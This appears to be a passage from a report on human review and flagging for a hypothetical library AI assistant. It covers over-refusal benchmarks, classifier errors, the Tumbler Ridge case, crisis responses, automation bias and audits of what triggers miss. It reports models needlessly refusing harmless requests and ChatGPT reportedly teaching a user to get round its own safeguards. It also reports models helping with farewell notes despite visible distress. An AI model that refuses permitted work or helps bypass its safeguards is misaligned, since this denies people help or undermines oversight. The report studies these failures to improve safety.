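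Researchers have studied the same mistake in the form of over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Researchers can measure over-refusal with XSTest, which has 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but aren't.

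The best current models now rarely fail these tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic sets as "close to saturated" for the six models it ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, across seven languages, the model refused none of the harmless but sensitive requests when developers called it directly and 0.34% of them on the company's own chat site. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which covers 610 conversations about mental health, Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6%, often when asked about psychiatric medication. Claude Fable 5 refused 0.5%, and the other 18 models refused none.

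Those results seem inconsistent with the 99.4% for rare diseases, probably because refusals have moved from the model to the software around it. Anthropic ran its own test without the extra safeguards it applies in production, including the classifiers that block whole subjects. A library that puts its own flagging classifier in front of the model can't use the "0%" to estimate how many harmless questions that classifier will stop.

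Other models still refuse a great deal, including the cheaper ones that a small organisation might run itself. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, many of them a few years old, and found needless refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.7%. One Llama model refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people. Another refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models run on an organisation's own machines also refused more when the prompt supplied a legal setting, so telling a model that it works for a court may make it refuse more. Needless refusals also occur with speech. Qwen3-Omni needlessly refused 48.8% of spoken requests in *AOR-Bench* (2026).

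Models that refuse more requests don't necessarily catch more harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models protein design requests that differed only in how dangerous the target was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the model that best separated dangerous requests from harmless ones ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at separating them than earlier versions, and it didn't detect any more of the dangerous ones.

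A model may refuse more often in English than in another language, or less often. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts about social groups in English and none of the same prompts in Swahili. Some of the English refusals may have been justified, in which case the model should have refused those prompts in Swahili too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that one model often refused harmless questions about intellectual property in Farsi and was less cautious in English. The software that counted refusals missed those in Farsi unless they came at the start of a reply, so automated counts may be too low in some languages.

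A needless refusal and a needless escalation start from the same misreading, but they affect the visitor differently. A visitor who is refused learns at once that she must look elsewhere, and no stranger reads her question, while one whose question is escalated loses time and some privacy but should eventually get an answer. Escalation is therefore the better mistake when the queue is short. If the queue is five days long, she would have been better off with an immediate refusal and a phone number. The two mistakes can also combine, since a model that escalates a question but refuses to draft a reply leaves the reviewer to write the whole answer, which can't be done in six minutes.

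### When protecting a culture slows its members down

The human rights questions are already a reason not to use a trigger that flags every mention of an Indigenous people, but its false positive rate can look excellent. Of the 50 daily questions that mention one, only 4 concern translation or protocol, so the library would hold 46 needlessly. Those 46 are 0.46% of all the questions outside the category, a lower false positive rate than that of the good classifier at the start, but they are 100% of the harmless questions that name an Indigenous people.

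This is likely to affect members of those peoples most. Say they ask 100 of the day's questions and name their own people in 20 of them, while everyone else names an Indigenous people in 30 of the other 9,900. The library then holds 20% of the members' questions and 0.3% of everyone else's. Although staff adopted the rule out of respect, a member of the nation who asks a question at her own library is about 66 times as likely to wait as anyone else.

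Slow answers also give people a reason to avoid a subject. A pupil whose homework is due tomorrow can write about the Romans instead and get help immediately. A manager with a long queue can shorten it by removing the nation's recordings from the assistant, and can describe this as caution. Over a few years, the assistant might say less and less about the nation, although nobody at the library wanted that.

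Visitors who learn what sets off the trigger can also work around it. If someone asks about "an old funeral song" without naming the nation, the system may answer without review, in which case the broad trigger has missed the question it was meant to catch while still delaying harmless ones.

These problems don't justify dropping the category. A wrong answer about protocol hurts members of the nation more than anyone else, and they may gladly accept a delay on ceremonial questions in return for a proper answer. The narrower trigger on ceremonial material limits the delay to those questions, and the library can use the nation's name only to choose the reviewer. Each month, the library should also tell the nation how long questions that name it wait and how long all other questions wait. If questions that name the nation wait much longer and few of the held questions concern ceremony, the trigger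 is too broad.

### What each remedy costs in missed cases

Remedies for over-flagging can all shorten the queue, but they differ in how many true cases they let through. The table applies several of them to the eligibility trigger, using invented but plausible error rates.

| Remedy | True cases reviewed | True cases missed | False flags reviewed | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 5 | 498 | 54 |
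| Higher threshold | 30 | 20 | 50 | 8 |
| Narrower definition | 42 | 8 | 75 | 12 |
| Second classifier | 43 | 7 | 50 | 9 |
| General information released at once | 43 | 7 | 98 | 14 |
| Limit of 100 a day, in random order | 8 | 42 | 92 | 10 |
| Limit of 100 a day, likeliest cases first | 35 | 15 | 65 | 10 |

Raising the threshold is the easiest change to make, since it only involves one number. But the same classifier usually can't cut its false positive rate to 0.5% and keep 90% recall. Here, raising the threshold saves 46 hours but misses 15 more true cases. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless questions from the same group that the category protects, as Sabadin and colleagues point out for dialects, raising the threshold also reduces that group's protection.

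*Narrower definition.* Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in August 2026 by rewriting its classifier's rules, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and then retraining it. The table uses that 85% figure, but the three extra missed cases are a guess, because Anthropic published no missed-case rate and confirmed only that the classifier still generally fires on dangerous content. Anthropic has also had to make flagging broader. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often.

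New wording can have unintended effects. When Wang and Song added the test's definition of hate speech to their prompt, one model started missing hate against immigrants, whom the definition didn't mention. The models also kept missing hate against women, even though the definition mentioned sex. Similarly, if the library's wording lists "grants, benefits and courses" but not apprenticeships, the software may miss apprenticeships. The library should therefore test any new wording on true cases from its records before using it.

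A second classifier checks only what the first one flagged. In the table, it keeps 95% of the true cases and removes 90% of the false ones, which avoids 450 reviews (45 hours of work) a day but misses two more cases. At $3 of a librarian's time and $2 of delay per question, the avoided reviews are worth $2,250 a day, so the second classifier is worthwhile unless a missed case costs more than about $1,100. The weak point is the assumption that it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Wang and Song found that all four of their models were wrong about the same sentence 9.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. A second classifier will probably help more if it reads the draft answer instead of rereading the question.

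The library could also release general information immediately and hold only personal advice for review. A visitor who asks whether she qualifies for a scholarship would get the published rules and the deadline at once, and a librarian would later assess her own case. Most of the wrongly flagged questions have no personal part, so they would need no review. This remedy helps visitors most because even those waiting for a librarian get something useful.

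It fails when the general part reveals the answer. If a visitor mentions her income and the assistant replies with the income limit, she will decide for herself whether she qualifies, and she may not know that the limit applies to the whole household. Anthropic saw a more serious version when testing Fable 5.1, which declined to name an injection dose and then gave specific details on making an injection safer. The risk is tolerable for eligibility questions, but for medication questions the library should release only text that a pharmacist has approved.

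A limit on the queue protects the staff but doesn't improve the flags. If staff reviewed cases in random order, they would reach only 8 of the 50 true cases. Reviewing the most likely cases first works much better, if the classifier's scores rank them well in every language. The table assumes that the library releases everything over the limit without review. It could instead send those visitors general information and a referral, which avoids unreviewed advice but leaves more than 400 people a day without the answer they asked for. A limit is best kept for unusual days, and a library that reaches it every week should fix the classifier or drop the category.

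Combining remedies shortens the queue further but also misses more true cases. Applying the narrower definition and then the second classifier would take under five hours a day and miss 10 true cases, twice as many as with no remedy.

Whichever remedy the library chooses, it should compare false flags across languages before and after, with enough questions in each language to trust the result. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 test cases per language to detect that one language has a 20% error rate when the others have 10%. With ten languages and only 100 cases each, the best and worst would differ by about nine percentage points by chance alone, so the library might spend months fixing a bias that doesn't exist.

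## What makes human review work once a case is flagged?

The outcome can be terrible even when software flags the right case and people read it promptly. The clearest example concerns OpenAI and a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort) reports that about a dozen employees then reviewed the posts to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers hadn't found the "credible and imminent planning" the company required for a referral.

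On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people and then herself, as Osman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*, reports.

The case was correctly flagged and escalated to people who could act on it. The failure was in either the threshold or the way the reviewers applied it, and outsiders can't easily tell which. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A journalist has since published some of the conversations. ChatGPT had taught the user how to get around its own safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

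The ban achieved little. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. A ban also alerts a user that someone has noticed, and it stops the company from seeing what the user does next.

### Where to set the threshold for a referral

OpenAI's new criteria let reviewers refer a case even if the user never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

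That is easy to say once the outcome is known. A better test would be how many other accounts the new criteria cover, but the letter doesn't include that number. According to the letter, work on the criteria started "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned, and might have found this one in time. Any deployer that changes a threshold should recheck recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

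A lower threshold has its own drawbacks. Van Dort relays OpenAI's concern that police may turn up at the home of someone who has broken no law, and adds that a startled person may react in a way that leads to serious harm. Police time is also limited. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and that ten of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 50 accounts, including four of the ten. Under a looser rule, they refer 1,000, including eight. If police can investigate every referral, the looser rule lets them reach four more attackers but requires 950 more investigations. If they can investigate only 100 and have to pick them at random, they reach fewer than one attacker on average under the looser rule, but still reach four under the strict one.

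A company can do more with a flagged case than ban the user or call the police. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria. The company may also notify a teenager's parents about signs of acute distress, and in April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. With these options, a company can lower its threshold for further review without sending police to more homes.

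People also disagree about who should set the threshold. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, told reporters that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, reports that the province has sued OpenAI in California, asserting that a single call to the police could have prevented the shooting. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that the province has also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold AI to account. Van Dort finds that Canadian and US law allowed OpenAI to report the user but didn't require it to. She proposes that companies report serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. She models this on the existing US tipline for child exploitation material, which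 companies must use or face fines.

Experts would probably judge such cases better than a company's staff. But a company that can be fined for reporting too little, with no penalty for reporting too much, will send the tipline a great many private conversations, so the experts could be overwhelmed too. Van Dort accepts that her proposal might not settle a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat wasn't clearly imminent.

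### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Suicide risk raises the same problem inside the AI system, before any person is involved. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and approved a marking scheme for each conversation, with items such as naming a suitable crisis service. Three language models did the marking, and when checked, their marks agreed well with clinicians' own.

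The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, but models did worse when they had to act. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified.

Although about a third of the conversations where the model had recognised the crisis failed, only about 2% offered no human help at all. Rein and colleagues checked 200 of the failed conversations and found that 5.5% offered none. Most of the failures gave incomplete or generic advice, such as "talk to someone you trust" where the clinicians wanted a particular crisis line. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of its final reply.

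Errors in recognising a crisis compound with errors in responding to it. In the paper's tests, models fully recognised the crisis about 68% of the time, but recognised it and gave every specified step only about 44% of the time. These standards are strict, and the conversations were simulated, with American services in mind. The study tested what models write, so it can't show whether a deployer's staff would have picked up the case.

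The library should therefore test recognition and handover separately. It could ask a crisis counsellor to write 100 messages and send them through the live system at different hours. The results might look like this:

| Step | Messages that got this far |
|---|---|
| The classifier flagged the message | 95 |
| The visitor saw the crisis line's number at once | 90 |
| An alert reached the person on duty | 80 |
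| Someone read it within five minutes | 60 |
| That person took the step the library's rules required | 54 |

The biggest loss occurs between the alert and someone reading it, and improving the classifier would not fix that. A manager who saw only the first row would miss this and think the system nearly perfect.

A filter can also respond to the wrong signal. Claude Fable 5, reached through an outside service, returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic or the outside service ran the filter. With Fable 5.1, the share of empty replies fell to 1.7%. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have scored the empty replies as successes.

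Some crises look like ordinary requests. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. It reported in August 2026 that newer models handled obvious crises much better but still struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) notes that most were too willing to help with farewell notes even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A library assistant that helps people write letters could easily make this mistake.

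### Why reviewers approve bad drafts

Once a case reaches a person, the main danger is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

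Flawed AI advice can mislead even doctors who have been trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

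Two other studies compare people's accuracy with and without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were unaided, although correct advice helped a great deal. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathologists estimate whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so the advice made them slightly less accurate overall.

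*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but very experienced readers still got more than half of those images wrong.

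People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Following wrong advice was fairly rare, at 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. The size of automation bias evidently depends on the task, so a library can't assume that the error rate from a mammogram study applies to its own reviewers.

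Human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes. The errors that reviewers miss tend to be omissions. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians were filtering out bad drafts. They were good at catching a wrong name or an unanswered question, but a failure to tell the patient to seek more urgent care was slightly more common in the drafts they used. The difference was only 1.1 percentage points in a small group, but it makes sense, because a reader has to know what a reply should include to notice that it's missing.

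### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer first needs to know the subject. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports on greenhouse gases. They caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, even though the instructions were on every screen. Similarly, a librarian checking a draft about warfarin could correct the spelling but miss a wrong dose. This supports the AI companies' insistence on a qualified person. The case for a community reviewer is stronger still, because she also has authority that can't be gained by studying.

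Reviewers need to see the conversation around a flagged message and the sources behind the draft. OpenAI's reviewers see the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. The library has good privacy reasons to show its reviewers only the flagged message, but they can't tell from that message alone that the assistant gave a crisis number earlier and later left it out. A workable compromise is to show the flagged message first, let the reviewer open the rest, and record who opened it and why. Sources matter too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial figures in drafts and could look up the original statements. It fixed the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so it missed errors only when it hadn't looked up the relevant line. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a pharmacist is surely more likely to check a dose if the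 drug's reference page is already open beside the draft.

It is harder to guarantee that reviewers have enough time. Clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, according to *For the record*. A pharmacist who spends ten minutes on each medication draft can review 45 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If her manager expects 150, she has three minutes for each and will probably start to skim. Among the pathologists, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

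She must also be able to stop an answer easily. Beck and colleagues found that people marked fewer figures as wrong when they then had to supply the right one. The effect was small, and the requirement reduced mistaken corrections as well as justified ones. Still, a reviewer who must write a replacement before rejecting a draft has a reason to let it pass. The library can give her a button that withholds the draft and sends the visitor a referral, so she can write the full answer later. Paying for accuracy is less promising, since a bonus made no clear difference in the same experiment.

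For the most dangerous questions, the reviewer can write an answer before seeing the AI's draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. The pharmacist could read the question about tonight's dose, type her own answer, such as "don't halve it, call the clinic", and only then see the draft. This gives up some of the time that drafting saves, so the library might use it for doses and not for grants. Showing her the model's explanation instead is a poorer substitute because, according to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when they make the answer easy to verify.

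### A written threshold and a way to disagree

Experts don't necessarily agree on whether a reply is good enough to send. When clinicians marked replies in DistressBench against specific written criteria, they agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they rated whether they would send the reply and how safe it was, they had no shared standard, and their kappa was about 0.05.

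The library's threshold should therefore describe things a reviewer can see. "Withhold the draft if it seems risky" lets each reviewer use her own standard. "Withhold any draft that tells someone to change, skip or stop a dose, unless a pharmacist has approved it" leaves much less to individual judgment. For threats, the library might require the duty manager to call the police if a visitor threatens a particular person or place, and to consult a named expert if the threat is vague but persistent. The second requirement avoids a gap in OpenAI's old rule, which did not clearly cover a user who was frightening but unspecific.

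A written rule will still be wrong sometimes, so reviewers need a way to challenge the result. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI employees "raised alarms" about the suspect months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal headline that Van Dort cites. Having many reviewers doesn't help if the worried ones have nobody else to turn to. At the library, any one reviewer should be able to send a case to an expert outside the queue, who must answer within a fixed time and record the reasons. One reviewer's worry shouldn't be enough to send the police to someone's home. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, and a library visitor should likewise be able to ask for a second reviewer.

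### Planted errors

None of this shows whether a particular reviewer is paying attention. If 2% of medication drafts are harmful, as in the earlier example, a pharmacist who approves everything without reading is right 98% of the time. The usual remedy is for the library to plant seeded test cases, which are drafts with known errors, among the real ones.

Suppose the library plants 20 drafts a month and the reviewer catches 16. Her score is 80%, but with so few cases her true rate could be from about 56% to 94%, so it would be unfair to rank her against a colleague who caught 18. After five months at the same rate, the range narrows to roughly 71–87%. At $10 a review, the 20 planted drafts cost $200 a month.

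The kind of error planted matters more than the number. If half the errors were swapped digits and half required knowledge of the rules, people like those in Beck and colleagues' experiment would catch about 57% overall and still miss most of the serious ones. Planted drafts should copy mistakes the assistant has made, including omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where he had deleted information. That result is about AI systems, but it fits what *For the record* reports about clinicians. The library could take a good reply about warfarin, remove the sentence on when bleeding is an emergency, and see who notices.

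The software must make it impossible for planted drafts to reach a real visitor, which is easiest if each belongs to an invented visitor with no return address. Reviewers should know that the library plants errors, though not where, and should learn straight away whether they caught each one. If every reviewer misses the same draft, the fault is probably in the screen, the workload or the written rule. The library should also have someone recheck a few of the good drafts that reviewers rejected, because reviewers may otherwise learn to pass the test by rejecting almost everything.

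### When no qualified reviewer is available

Staffing one post around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes between four and five full-time employees, not counting holiday cover. A library won't have that many pharmacists, let alone that many speakers of a less common language, so it has to decide in advance what each flagged visitor gets when nobody can review the draft.

| Flagged at 2 a.m. | What the visitor gets at once | What happens next |
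|---|---|---|
| "I don't want to be here any more" | A fixed message with the crisis line and emergency number | An alert goes to the person on call, if there is one |
| Tonight's warfarin dose | The out-of-hours medical line's number | A pharmacist reads the case in the morning |
| Whether she qualifies for a grant | The published rules and the deadline | A librarian answers the next working day |
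| The meaning of the funeral song, with both of the nation's reviewers away | The contact details of the nation's office | The draft waits until one of them is back |
| A dose, in a language that no available pharmacist reads | The medical line's number, in a text that a fluent speaker checked beforehand | A pharmacist answers through an interpreter |

The first row is an exception to review before release. Holding a reply leaves someone in crisis without an answer, and an empty reply scores zero in DistressBench because the person may feel abandoned. It is better to send wording that a crisis specialist has already approved and alert a person at the same time. The models' record in DistressBench is a good reason not to let the assistant write this message. O'Leary promises local helplines when ChatGPT has a user's location, and a town library can list the helplines in its area.

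A case should never count as approved because time ran out. Some queueing software releases or closes a case after a set period, so a deployer has to make sure that a draft nobody has read ends in a referral. A draft should also end in a referral when the only person available is unqualified to review it. A librarian on the night shift can check that the visitor received the right phone number, but if she approves the warfarin draft, the record will show a human review even though nobody qualified checked it.

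Machine translation is useful for sorting messages in languages the reviewer doesn't read. From a rough English version, she can usually tell that a message is about an overdose and needs a reply now. She shouldn't rely on a translation to approve an answer, because it may hide an error in the original or drop a "not". Several libraries could share one paid reviewer for each language, or keep an interpreting service on call. They could also prepare checked translations of the dozen most important messages, which would cost little and be available at any hour.

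If a category regularly has no reviewer at night, visitors who ask about it then get only a message telling them to wait. The library should say on the first screen that no reviewer is available, before a visitor types out details such as her mother's medical history, and give the phone number of someone who can answer at that hour.

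## How can triggers be checked for what they miss?

A reviewer can only correct the answers that reach her. Suppose two visitors complain to the library about answers that nobody reviewed. The assistant told one of them that a mushroom from her garden was safe to eat, and no trigger fired because nobody had thought to list wild food. The other asked in Somali whether he qualified for a grant, and the classifier didn't recognise the question, although the library has an eligibility trigger.

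The mushroom question belongs to a missing category, wild food, while the grant question is a missed case in a category already on the list. Retraining the classifier would help it catch questions like the one about the grant, but it would still miss the mushroom question until staff added wild food, because it looks only for listed categories. Staff can estimate how many eligibility questions slip through because they know what an eligibility question is. They can also search for missing categories and may find some, but they can't sample subjects that nobody has thought of, so the search can never show that none remain.

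### Looking for missing categories

The quickest check is to compare the library's list with the legal and company lists. For each entry on those lists, staff record that the library has a trigger for it, that the library blocks such requests entirely, or why the library left it out. They should repeat the comparison whenever the assistant gains a new ability. For example, an assistant that starts submitting benefit forms falls under a part of OpenAI's list that didn't apply when it only answered questions. The comparison would still miss the mushroom and funeral song cases, because those lists mostly cover licensed professions and decisions about people.

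Complaints and incident reports can reveal both. For each one, staff ask which trigger should have fired, and if no trigger covers the subject, it becomes a candidate for the cost test. But people complain only about errors they notice. The visitor with the mushroom found out quickly, while someone who got a false account of the funeral song may repeat it for years. Librarians at the desk will recognise some errors that visitors don't, so the library could ask them to log every wrong answer they hear about and exchange these logs with other libraries.

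### Grouping questions without the list

The library can group its real questions by topic and then compare the groups with its list to find subjects that nobody has complained about yet. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic groups conversations with Claude by topic without having staff read them. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software turns each summary into a series of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the summaries whose numbers are close together. A model gives each group a title and description, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains private information.

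In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio identified the topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which would be about $5 a day at the library's volume.

The groups can also expose missed cases. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but some groups had high scores and few flags. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of a group of unrestricted roleplays on sensitive themes. The library could likewise have a model score its drafts for possible harm. If a group about identifying mushrooms had a high score and no flags, it would probably be a missing category.

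This kind of grouping works badly when people describe different problems in the same words. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) categorises posts from a Reddit forum on relationships. Two standard topic models found only two broad groups, because people write about infidelity and controlling behaviour in much the same words. So six language models read the posts one at a time, and either reused an existing category or proposed a new one. They produced 930 labels, which another model merged into 70 categories.

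Four models then sorted 11,565 posts into the 70 categories, and all four agreed on only 17.8% of them. They often disagreed about whether a post described harm at all. In one post, a woman with severe anxiety about large groups wrote that her boyfriend insisted on spending every weekend with his family. One model filed this under boundary violations, while the other three chose neutral headings such as family conflict. The library could use such disagreements to find questions that a person should look at, such as one that one model labels "poisoning risk" and three label "gardening".

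### Why rare subjects disappear

Only 4 of the library's 10,000 daily questions concern Indigenous translation or protocol, or about 120 a month. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version of Clio with an average of about 150 conversations per group. A month of these questions is smaller than one such group, so the software will probably divide them among larger groups on related topics, such as "music" and "local history". Each group's title would then describe the majority of its questions and not mention ceremony.

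Clio's privacy rules can remove a small group even after it forms. Clio counts details that could identify a village of 100 people as private, so a group whose description names a very small nation might not pass the final privacy check. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops Clio's minimum group sizes and final privacy check, and lets only a few authorised staff see the results.

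Stronger privacy makes the problem worse. *Urania* describes a Google system that summarizes groups of conversations with a formal guarantee of differential privacy, which means that adding or removing any one conversation barely changes the probability of any result. The system adds random noise to the grouping and to the size of each group, and a model writes the summaries from common keywords alone. The summaries covered 72.3% of the topics that an unprotected system found when privacy was set to its weakest level, but only 7.8% at the strongest, where the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The first step up in privacy removed only 11% of the summaries but cut topic coverage by 36%, so some kinds of conversation probably disappear well before others. Readers might not notice the gaps, because a model acting as judge preferred the private summaries in 62–70% of comparisons.

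Some of this loss is unavoidable. A guarantee that hides any one person's conversation must also hide a subject that only one person raised.

Groups are still a good guide to common subjects. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) found that large Clio groups gave much the same picture of AI use across occupations as individual conversations did. To find rare subjects, the library could read the labels before a model merges them, especially those that only one model proposed. Reading a list of 930 labels takes perhaps an hour. The library should also change van Nuenen's instructions, which asked for labels general enough to fit other posts. It can also search its questions for words that communities supply during the consultation, such as place names and song titles in several spellings.

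### Sampling the questions that nobody reviewed

Staff must read some of the unflagged questions to estimate how many cases the library's triggers miss. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels on flagged items alone can't put any useful limit on what a filter missed. The library's queue would look exactly the same even if every unflagged question were a true case.

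Lawyers who search large document collections for evidence use an elusion test to check what the search missed. They read a random sample of the documents the search left out and count the relevant ones.

The library's eligibility trigger flags 543 questions a day and leaves 9,457 unflagged. Suppose staff read 3,000 random unflagged questions from the past month and find no eligibility questions among them. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%. The library can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. (As a rule of thumb, this upper bound is 3 divided by the sample size.)

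That rate still allows 9 or 10 missed cases a day. The trigger catches 45, so even with a sample of 3,000 questions, its recall could be as low as 45 out of about 54.5, or 83%. Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) warns that small samples with no misses give a misleading impression of perfect recall.

The library would also be lucky to find no misses. In the example, the trigger misses 5 cases a day, so 3,000 questions would most likely contain one or two of them. If the library found one miss, it could claim only that recall is at least 75%. If it found two, it could claim only at least 69%.

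To rule out 10 or more missed cases among one day's 9,457 unflagged questions, staff would need to read about 2,450 at random and find none. A better way of choosing questions could reduce that number, but only to a limited extent. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that staff must read at least 850 questions on average if a method is to work whatever the pattern of misses and clear a perfect trigger 95% of the time. This limit holds even if the method uses what staff have found so far to choose the next question.

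The library also should not copy a sample size from another field. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal review on samples of 2,399, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. Two percent of the library's unflagged questions is 189 a day, nearly four times the number of eligibility questions visitors ask.

In the US patent dispute *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a low elusion rate wasn't enough to end the search. The court-appointed special master, Favro, explained in July 2023 that one company had read 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 documents its search left out and found two relevant ones. That rate of 0.08% still implied about 530 missed documents in a collection that had since grown to 662,502. The other company then proposed one more search term, which turned up 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample.

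Favro thought this raised questions about the test's reliability, and he ordered a further search. The order was sensible, but the sample hadn't failed, because it covered only 0.4% of the documents and so had about a one in nine chance of including any of the 28. The library needs both random samples, which are good for estimating how much a search has missed, and targeted searches, which are much better at finding it.

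The library should also measure what happens after a question is flagged. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises software vendors and commentators for suggesting that only the software needs testing, when recall depends on the whole effort. Suppose the classifier catches 45 of 50 true cases, but the library limits its queue to 100 questions a day, so staff review only 35 of the 50. Recall for visitors is then 70%, although the classifier's recall was 90%.

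### Separate samples for small groups

Suppose 200 of the daily unflagged questions are in Somali, and all five missed cases are among them. The trigger catches every eligibility question in the other languages and none in Somali, but its overall recall is still 90%.

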